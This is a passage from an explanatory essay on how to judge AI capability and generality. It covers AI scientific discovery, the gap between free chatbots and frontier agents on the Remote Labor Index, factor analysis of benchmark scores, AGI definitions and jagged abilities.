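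Together, the two benchmarks suggest that models may be ready to design studies (level 3) before they are ready to choose problems (level 5). The gap may be smaller in fields where researchers can test ideas quickly. Hall and Myers mention that, according to some analyses, AI already exceeds a human expert baseline at directing experiments in AI research.

### Collins's objection

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins argues that scientific discovery requires taking part in a community that can invent language for unforeseen problems. He thinks AI lacks this, and that it is more basic than good taste in questions.

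Collins starts from the difference between closed and open problems. In a closed problem, people have already settled the rules, the data or what counts as an answer. Chess and predicting protein structures are both closed problems. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in these areas that people couldn't, and AI's recent results in mathematics fit this part of his argument.

Solving an open problem also requires deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. In the 1980s, people claimed that the program BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins replies that BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler also had to separate the useful observations from the noise. King agrees that the rediscovery itself wasn't what made BACON important, but values the program for showing that a machine could carry out part of the discovery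 process in explicit steps.

Collins counts molecular biology as "hypernormal" science, where researchers agree on the basic entities and relationships and mostly need to explore more of them. He could therefore accept everything Anthropic says about its enzyme system without giving up his objection.

Collins thinks AI can't do the rest because he locates human intelligence in groups, not in individual brains. English, for example, exists because a society speaks it, and no single speaker controls how it develops. People become scientists in a similar way, by absorbing a group's language and practices. Language models can seem like members because they have learned from what such groups write, but he thinks careful observers can still see the difference at the frontier.

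The history of chemistry shows why new language can matter. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. When they began explaining it as a reaction with oxygen, they also changed what they measured and which results needed explaining. Even a perfect summary of every earlier book about phlogiston wouldn't have produced these changes.

A language model can easily invent words, however, so Collins needs the stronger claim that AI can't produce a concept that changes how a field works unless it takes part in the field. King partly agrees, since he regards inventing concepts that a machine's designers didn't supply as an unsolved problem. But he expects better AI systems to solve it, while Collins thinks solving it requires belonging to a group.

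A new concept may not have to come from inside the group that eventually uses it. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, proposed that the continents move, and most geologists took decades to accept the idea. His case shows that someone can form a useful concept long before the relevant experts adopt it, though it doesn't refute Collins, because Wegener was still a scientist.

It would count against Collins if scientists in an unsettled field adopted a new concept from an AI system that hadn't worked with them, and did so because it helped them decide what to measure. Another protein structure or theorem wouldn't be enough. Collins might reply that the system joined the community once scientists began to discuss its idea. To keep his claim testable, he would have to specify in advance how much contact counts as membership.

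### Deriving general relativity from what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test for AGI that requires this kind of conceptual leap. The test, which The Free Press Journal reported in "'It's Soon'" in October 2026, is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

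Much of what the system would need already existed in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity, and mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). But Einstein took until 1915 to complete a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time.

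The answer would be easy to check. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, while his finished theory of general relativity gives about 1.75. A system that derived the higher value from equations that also explained Mercury's orbit would have gone well beyond its training data.

Running the test fairly would be harder. A single later textbook in the training data could give away the answer, as could a modern introduction to an old book. The prompt matters too, as in the enzyme case. Someone who asked for a theory of gravity based on curved space would have supplied the most important idea. Even a request for a better theory of gravity would point the system to the right problem, so success would show at most level 4 autonomy. A system that identified gravity as the problem without being told would be much closer to level 5.

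A clean success would be strong evidence against Collins, because the system would have found a new way to describe gravity without taking part in any community of physicists. Collins could reply that physicists today would recognise the answer because they already use the language of curved spacetime, whereas Einstein had to persuade people who didn't.

Repeated failure to derive general relativity would count against a system's claim to be AGI by Hassabis's standard only if the system had first shown it understood the physics of 1911 as well as a good physicist of the time. Otherwise, the problem might be that too little text from before 1911 survives to train a strong model. Few people could have derived the theory either, so a system could fail and still match most scientists. If a system passed the test but then contributed no new concepts to current physics over several years, the test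 would seem a poor predictor of the ability to make discoveries.

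## The argument that chatbots misrepresent the state of AI

Few people have watched an AI system design a study or search a DNA database. Most have typed questions into a chatbot, and many judge AI by the answers. Waslekar's spectrum began as a complaint about executives who did this. Critics of the habit usually run three arguments together:

1. Coverage: AI includes vision, robotics, forecasting and much else that no chatbot displays.
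2. Access: the chatbot a person tries may run a far weaker model than the best one.
3. Use: a short conversation doesn't show what the same model can do as an agent with tools and hours to work.

A person can avoid one of these mistakes and still make the others. For example, someone who pays for the best model but only asks it for recipes won't learn what AI agents or weather forecasting systems can do.

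### What no chatbot displays

Kerry and Mishra tried to map the whole field of AI using data from Papers with Code, a website that ranked AI models by their results on research tests. They sorted the site's more than 20,000 tasks into domains and subdomains. Language models cover only part of the map, which also includes medical diagnosis, robotics and game-playing. Some tasks are specific, such as sharpening low-resolution video or working out an object's position in three dimensions.

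The map is good evidence that AI research is broad, but weaker evidence about where the important progress is, because researchers build tests for many reasons and a count of tasks weights obscure and vital ones equally. The 20,000 tasks also do not imply 20,000 systems, since a single language model can attempt translation, summarising and question-answering, which researchers have traditionally tested separately.

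Kerry and Mishra warn that a national strategy built around language models could crowd out investment in other kinds of AI. Their examples of specialised systems include GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, and DeepFleet, which Amazon uses to direct robot traffic. The Cicero Institute's *Chatbots are not AI* reports that Uber Freight used machine learning to cut the share of miles that trucks drive empty from about 30%, the American average, to between 10% and 15%. The institute campaigns against heavy regulation of AI and wants lawmakers to see which other uses of AI a law aimed at chatbots might slow down, but readers can accept its examples without sharing its politics.

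In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare the term "AI" to the word "vehicle" in an imaginary world with no separate words for cars, bikes and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, they call car dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive.

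The comparison is most useful for thinking about failures. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case in which a system predicted that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care after 17 days. At that point she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walker, but her insurance payments stopped anyway. Better chatbots wouldn't have helped her, because predicting one person's recovery is a different problem from writing good text.

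Hargadon (2026), in *What We're Calling AI Is Not Just One Thing*, points out that a tendency to make things up is a devastating fault in a research assistant but is irrelevant to facial recognition, which worries people because it works.

Bender goes further and argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined the term in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. The project was to cover programming languages, the theory of computation, artificial neurons and other subjects, and McCarthy needed a name that would tie them together and appeal to the funder. Bender thinks the name still works as marketing. Separate, purpose-built systems play chess, translate and predict how proteins fold, but to people who believe that one technology does all three, it seems able to learn anything.

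This is a fair description of AlphaFold and Stockfish. It fits translation and programming less well, since people now use the same general-purpose model for both. The vehicle comparison has a similar weakness, because a bicycle can't also serve as a truck, while one language model can replace several unrelated older programs.

The historian Thomas Haigh gives an account of how chatbots came to stand for all of AI in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM. During the 2010s, the AI systems that made headlines recognised patterns, played Go or predicted protein structures. AI researchers looked down on internet chatbots, most of which used canned scripts, and one prominent researcher wrote that they weren't AI at all.

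Before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI executives called it a "low key research preview" of a model they already had. ChatGPT was so popular that OpenAI and Google reorganised their product plans around chatbots. Protein folding and drug discovery received less public attention.

Haigh thinks the public was ready to see chatbots as representative of AI. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence through typed conversation, and people have associated AI with talking machines ever since. On this account, chatbots came to represent AI because they were popular and matched an old idea of what a thinking machine would do, and neither reason suggests that they are typical of AI systems.

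### Which models people use

OpenAI told journalists in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that more than 100 million of them, or about 8%, paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Earlier in the year, The Decoder put the share at about 5%, though the two figures may count business users differently. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Bank of America's customer transactions suggest about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February. Many more people have access through an employer or a university, but most ChatGPT users have the free version.

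For much of 2026, the free version of ChatGPT gave people OpenAI's quickest model unless they asked for another. OpenAI also has reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. When it launched GPT-5 in 2025, it added a router, software that decides which model should handle each question. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said this raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Most people in both groups still weren't using them.

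In December 2025 OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and those on its $5 plan. Unless these users selected a reasoning model themselves, their answers again came from GPT-5.2 Instant, which The Decoder describes as the fastest and cheapest model in its series. OpenAI said it made the change because these users preferred ordinary chat. Many people don't want to wait several minutes for a reply, so the gap is partly their own choice.

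By August 2026, OpenAI was giving free users unlimited text chats with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a "Think" button for harder questions. These changes narrowed the gap for anyone who knew to press the button. Paying users had a slider to set how much thought went into each answer.

The way people reach a model can matter as much as what they pay. In April 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the text version. When asked, the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Models can be wrong about themselves, but the date fits Willison's view that the model dated from the time of GPT-4o, about two years earlier. He thought few people realised this because people expect the AI that can hold a spoken conversation to be the cleverest.

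Willison was responding to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder. Karpathy had written that voice mode could get the simplest questions wrong while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, spent an hour successfully restructuring a large program or finding security holes. According to The Decoder, he described two groups of people talking past each other. One group had formed its opinion from free or outdated models, while the other used the latest models for professional work in programming, mathematics and research.

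Karpathy gave two reasons why the second group had seen much more progress. Software can check whether code passes its tests, which gives developers a clear signal for reinforcement learning (a kind of training that rewards successful attempts), while essays are harder to score. Businesses also pay more for code, so AI companies put more staff on it.

Even paying customers rarely see a model at its best. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 65 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from nine sets of tests, the highest score at the time. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) notes that each task took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54, and that the model took more than four minutes to begin its answer. One user told Michigan Public that she paid $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together, which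 is less than the cost of two such tasks.

Some abilities are not available to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Researchers and security teams can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer of these limits. Ordinary users may lose little outside sensitive subjects, since Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%. The laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, and have used some of them to settle famous open problems in mathematics.

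So the access argument is right about the facts, but how much the gap misleads someone depends on what they want to know. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports OpenAI data showing that practical advice made up 28.1% of requests, writing 21% and coding help only 4.6%. A free model is probably nearly as good as the best one at suggesting a dinner or softening an email. Someone who tries only these tasks could upgrade, notice almost no difference and reasonably conclude that AI has stopped improving.

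### What a model can do with tools and time

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects that people have been paid to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced it for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company. It works as follows:

1. The team bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers, mostly through the hiring platform Upwork, and added some projects that it found elsewhere. It started with 550 from the freelancers and kept 240 in all after checking and filtering. They cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis.
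2. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do it and the professional's finished work. One client, for example, wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone.
3. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, but not the professional's work, and produces its own version with whatever software its setup provides.
4. Three people compare the two versions and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The majority view counts.

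The main result is the automation rate, the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half had cost more than $200. A few had taken over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects out of 240. GPT-5 reached 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so they were cheaper than average.

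Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted or unusable files and 36% were incomplete. One agent submitted eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues think many failures happened because the agents couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant watching a video or moving around a 3D model. The agents did best at sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and simple interactive charts.

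The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is limited evidence that their judgments were reliable, because two judges who each rejected 97.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. But the team also rechecked every success, and faults like a missing file are hard to dispute. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes harder to judge.

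Scores then rose quickly:

| Published | Best agent | Automation rate | Approximate projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of the increase came from a better setup for the agents. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the mid-2026 tests, in which each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved it or the project reached its spending limit, which was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The testers found that this critic improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

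Better models probably explain most of the latest jump. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 21.3%, all at their highest effort settings. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a setting below its highest. Someone whose view of Anthropic's best model was one release out of date would have underestimated its score by more than half.

The index supports the use argument, but indirectly, because nobody gave the same models the same projects in an ordinary chat. The nearest comparison is in the original study, where GPT-5 completed about four projects when it worked through typed commands and about two when it operated a graphical desktop. Those numbers are tiny, but they fit the common-sense view that a model's tools affect what it can do. A five-minute conversation also seems unlikely to show whether a model can animate a 60-second advertisement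 in time with a voiceover.

The time a task takes a person isn't a reliable guide to whether AI can do it, either. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. In minutes, they could finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Because of this jaggedness, someone who sees a chatbot fail at a small job can't conclude that it would fail at a large one.

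In October 2025, however, anyone who judged AI models by their conversation would have overestimated them as workers. The models of the time conversed fluently and scored well on tests of knowledge, but they failed at least 97% of the freelance projects. Karpathy thinks this changed that December. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that many people had met AI as a "ChatGPT-adjacent thing" and needed to look again, because agents had started to work coherently over long tasks.

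Fable 5.2 still failed on most of the projects, and the index leaves out jobs that require talking to a client or working in a team. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a more demanding test, in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The two results are compatible, because a client who buys one finished logo can be satisfied with less than an employer who has to rely on someone's judgement every day.

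### Language models are spreading into other fields

The coverage argument assumes that progress in language models reveals little about the rest of AI, which was a safer assumption in 2020 than it is now. Anthropic reports scores for its language models in robotics and protein design as well as coding and office work. On a simulated robotics test, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. On a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%.

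These are still tests of particular skills. A robot in a simulation doesn't have to deal with a worn gear or a wet floor, and a model that designs proteins may depend on specialised tools. But Kerry and Mishra would put these tasks in quite different parts of their map, and one company's general-purpose models can now do both.

The Cicero Institute, which argues that chatbots are not AI, similarly concedes that robots are learning to handle the physical world through the training techniques behind chatbots. If the same methods drive progress in both, someone who follows language models closely will learn something about where robotics is going.

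Kerry and Mishra report that generative tools are "rapidly absorbing functions once handled by specialized systems", and mention facial recognition, medical imaging and fraud detection. A customer service chatbot, for instance, may now sort complaints, look up records and personalise its replies, tasks that once took separate models. They base the claim partly on surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which the gap between the share of companies using any AI and the share using generative AI shrank from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 7 in 2024.

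That figure doesn't by itself show much absorption. Suppose that 55 companies out of 100 use AI and 33 of them use generative AI. If 15 of the other 22 AI users buy a chatbot subscription to help with marketing, the gap falls from 22 to 7, even if all 15 keep their existing AI systems, such as fraud detectors. Kerry and Mishra also write that most systems for self-driving cars and medical imaging still use specialised models, and that generative AI often acts as a front end while specialised systems supply the intelligence behind it. Haigh likewise saw chatbots becoming interfaces to programs that work by completely different methods.

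Both patterns are probably common. A language model that takes over the sorting of complaints replaces a specialised system, while one that passes a question to a weather model and puts the forecast into words only makes that system easier to access. A user who credits the chatbot with the forecast is making the mistake described in the coverage argument.

Hargadon thinks language models have changed essentially nothing about the systems that score loans, screen job applications and recommend bail. For these systems, the coverage argument is as strong as it ever was. In fields like robotics and programming, however, the best language models are becoming a better guide to AI as a whole. These advances come from the newest models, often running as agents, which most people haven't tried, so free chatbots aren't becoming a better guide.

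### Chatbots can also make AI look better than it is

Writers who say that chatbots misrepresent AI usually mean that chatbots lead people to underestimate it. But people can also overestimate AI, because they tend to take fluent language as a sign of competence. This happened with ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA followed rules that turned a user's statements into questions. As Bender explains, if someone typed "You hate me", it could reply by asking what made them think so. Weizenbaum was shocked at how people reacted to such a simple program.

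One of Haigh's examples from ChatGPT's early years is a lawyer, Steven Schwartz, who submitted a brief citing cases ChatGPT had invented. When the other side questioned them, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it invented those too. The references were well formatted, and Schwartz assumed the program had looked them up.

Haigh's other example is the Monty Hall problem. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car rather than a goat. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, which most people find surprising. ChatGPT explained this very well.

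Haigh then changed a word or two to create six versions in which switching wouldn't help, and ChatGPT recommended switching in all of them. In one, the host had already revealed the car behind door 3, and ChatGPT still advised switching to door 2. Someone who asked only the standard question would have concluded that ChatGPT understood probability.

Haigh tested a model from 2024 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 would probably get these right. But as models improve, their mistakes become harder to notice. One project in the Remote Labor Index required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen.

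The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI agent in place of human judges. The testers adjusted the agent to match people's verdicts on earlier models, then applied it to two newer ones. It put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Claude Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The testers think it scored the models too high because it couldn't operate the design software well enough to inspect the work.

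## Whether generality is a single measurable quantity

One number describes an AI system well only if the system's abilities tend to rise and fall together. Any single spectrum of AI relies on this assumption, and so does someone who hears a chatbot explain the Monty Hall problem and concludes that it understands probability. The assumption usually holds for people. A pupil who is good at algebra is probably also good at physics, and may well have a larger vocabulary than most.

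Psychologists have studied for more than a century how far generality in people is a single measurable quantity, and researchers have recently applied the same methods to language models.

### How many tests become one number

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. This tendency is measured by a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Correlations between mental tests are nearly all positive, and Spearman proposed that a single general ability, g, explained them.

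Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the one dimension that best summarises a set of scores:

1. Put every test on the same scale by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation.
2. Give each test a weight, and add up each person's weighted scores to get a total.
3. Choose the weights that spread these totals out as much as possible, while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed.
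4. Work out how much of the variation in all the tests this one dimension accounts for.

If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the first principal component explains (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n of the variance, where n is the number of tests. For five tests, this share is 52% if the correlation is 0.4 and 100% if it is perfect. If the five tests are unrelated, the share is 20%, which is the variance of a single test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40% to 60% as the usual figure for human tests.

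A high share doesn't prove that one ability causes all the scores. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. A history exam and a maths word problem, for example, both require reading. On this view, g summarises a person's abilities without causing them, as a stock-market index summarises the prices of its stocks.

A high share also doesn't measure how many things a person or model can do. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 on mathematics, and 2, 4 and 6 on remembering earlier conversations. The correlation is exactly 1, so a single factor explains all the differences between them, even though the best model remembers almost nothing.

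### The general factor in language models

Krakauer, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, treated language models as if they were people taking a set of tests. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, partly because developers stop reporting old tests once models have mastered them. His main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science).

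One factor, which he calls G, explained 90% of the variation in these scores, far more than g does for people. On a scale from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models (Llama 2 70B Chat) to 100 for the strongest (o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI), GPT-4 scored 58. Across a wider set of eight benchmarks, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.82.

Some of this correlation comes from progress over time. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age, though neither causes the other. In the same way, a 2024 model could beat a 2023 model on every test even if the abilities tested were unrelated. To allow for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The average correlation was still 0.71, which by the formula above gives a share of (1 + 4 × 0.71)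 / 5, or 77%. Ilić and Gignac, whose earlier study Krakauer cites, found a figure of about 66% in a much larger sample of 591 models.

So there is good evidence that a model that is unusually strong for its time on one of these tests will probably be strong on the others. Krakauer's more striking claim is that this general factor has been weakening:

| Period | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by G |
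|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the rise to a period when every laboratory followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, and the fall to specialisation in reasoning, code and tool use. He concludes that AI is spreading into more dimensions of ability instead of moving towards a single general intelligence. He would prefer researchers to ask how many dimensions intelligence has and to focus less on AGI.

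The evidence for the fall is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to test the last figure statistically, and his tests didn't confirm a second factor in any period. Even the drop from 92% to 77% is based on just seven models at each end.

Rising scores could also explain the weaker correlations. The average rose from 59% to 80% between those two periods. When most models are close to full marks, the remaining differences between them are small and due more to chance, which weakens the correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

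Krakauer also argues that G hides trade-offs. After he removed it, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain one kind of ability partly at the expense of another. But most of this pattern is an arithmetic result of removing G. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in G, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and positive scores on some tests have to be offset by negative scores on others. With five tests, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25 even without real trade-offs.

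The pairs that remained positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with PhD-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic correlated with programming at 0.53. This suggests that models differ in their balance between hard reasoning and routine execution, although 19 models are too few to confirm this.

A more basic limit is that this kind of analysis uses only differences between models, so it can't detect a weakness they all share, however many models it includes. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and the test contributes nothing to G.

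### Scoring each ability separately

*A Definition of AGI*, whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, starts from a list of abilities instead. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to a century of human tests. The theory keeps g but places several broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, beneath it. Hendrycks and his colleagues chose ten abilities, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and set full marks at the level of a well-educated adult. A system would need 100 points to be AGI.

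| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. The gain came from seven of the ten abilities, and 13 of those points came from mathematics and reasoning. Neither model could store new long-term memories, which is the kind of shared weakness that Krakauer's method can't detect.

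Because each ability is capped at 10 points, the score also measures breadth more than peak performance. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so a successor that proved famous conjectures would score no higher in that subject. Testers have to assess each ability by hand, and the published table stops at GPT-5, so it is little help in judging the models of late 2026.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different set of ten abilities, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

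How general a model appears would depend on which list of abilities is used. Hendrycks's group gives mathematics and reading and writing a combined fifth of all points, and counts understanding other people's minds as one part of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a separate faculty. A model that is excellent at mathematics but bad at judging when a colleague is upset would therefore look better on the first list.

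Burnell and colleagues want testers to keep the tasks private and to vary their format and difficulty. People would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show, for each faculty, the percentage of people the system outperforms and the uncertainty in that estimate.

They expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Much of the testing of this hypothesis hasn't happened yet, but the opposite would be surprising. They think a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations.

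Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it. They are positively correlated, so the true share must be higher, but it is probably still well below half. A system that met this standard would be more evenly capable than most of the people it was compared with.

### What an average can hide

A total such as 57 doesn't show how evenly a system's abilities are spread. Take two invented systems with scores out of 100 in each of ten abilities:

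| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 57 in all ten | 100 in five, 14 in the other five |
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 57 | About 37 |
| Lowest score | 57 | 14 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, which for System D is √(100 × 14), or about 37.

The arithmetic mean suits a set of separate questions that each require one ability, with every ability appearing equally often. If the scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, both systems will get 57% of the set right, and D's failures on some questions won't affect its answers to the rest.

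Most jobs aren't like that, because a mistake in one step can ruin the others. Suppose a job has two steps, one where D is strong and one where it is weak, and each score is the chance of success at that step. D will finish the job 14% of the time (1 × 0.14), while C will finish it 32% of the time (0.57 × 0.57). The geometric mean reflects this better because it also multiplies the scores, so one low score pulls it down sharply.

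The geometric mean can penalize weaknesses too heavily, though. Any zero makes the whole score zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero because of their long-term memory scores, even though GPT-5 is plainly better. Averages are also not much help to someone who knows which abilities a job needs. If both steps are in D's strong areas, D will succeed every time, while C will still succeed only 32% of the time. A company that can assign work in D's weak areas to a person should probably choose D.

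### Jagged abilities

Real models look more like System D than System C. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI's abilities as profoundly uneven, with excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. She writes that a person's skill at one task can often predict their skill at similar tasks, but that this isn't true of AI.

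One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double the number he picked on Friday, though five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but a careless solver might subtract the five smaller ones. All the models they tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals.

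Mitchell's claim doesn't contradict Krakauer's correlations, because the two involve different comparisons. Krakauer compared models with one another, and a model that beats its rivals at mathematics will probably beat them at programming too. Mitchell compares a model's skills with what the same skills would imply in a person. A pupil who can solve olympiad problems won't be confused by small kiwis, but a model that can solve them might be, even if it is the best model available at both kinds of problem.

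Mitchell also points out that people who design tests for humans assume that no test-taker has memorised thousands of books and a large part of the internet. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its 2021 training cutoff and much worse on later ones, which suggests that its training data included many of the earlier problems.

Unevenness also appears within a single kind of task. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, some in several versions, on 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model kept suggesting ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of valid ideas. Across models, these scores correlated strongly (0.76) with scores on a similar test of general creativity, but this leaves about 42% of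 the variation in scientific scores unexplained (1 − 0.76²), and the two tests ranked the models differently. Anthropic's models did relatively better on the scientific questions, while OpenAI's improved at general creativity but seemed to level off on science.

The strongest models also varied the most from one question to the next, producing long runs of ideas on some and very few on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was strong in condensed matter physics (the study of solids and liquids) but weaker in nanoscience. Systems that combined several models came up with more valid ideas than any single model, as one would expect if the models had different strengths.

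Some of this variation is less surprising because a model that averages 30 ideas per question can vary far more than one that averages three. The test also rewards quantity more than quality. An idea counted if another language model gave it a coherence score of only 15 out of 100, and nobody tested the ideas in a laboratory.

For users, uneven reliability can be worse than an average suggests. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions whose answers the model knows, and the planks between them sag more when the gap is longer. If half the gaps are 2 metres and half are 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But 80% of the bridge's length is over long gaps, so the average gap beneath someone crossing it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres.

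Doubling the number of pylons would shrink the gaps to 1 and 4 metres. The whole bridge would be safer, but people would still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer gaps. This may be why users keep running into surprising failures as average scores improve. Gans assumes that new knowledge leaves the pattern of gaps unchanged, but developers who find a gap can train a model specifically to close it. Users who have learned where the long gaps are can also avoid them.

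The failures seem to be changing. The models that failed the kiwi problems are now old. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, calls it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is close to matching most experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the remaining unevenness is no longer about simple errors or invented facts, which makes it harder to describe.

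### Index scores and real work

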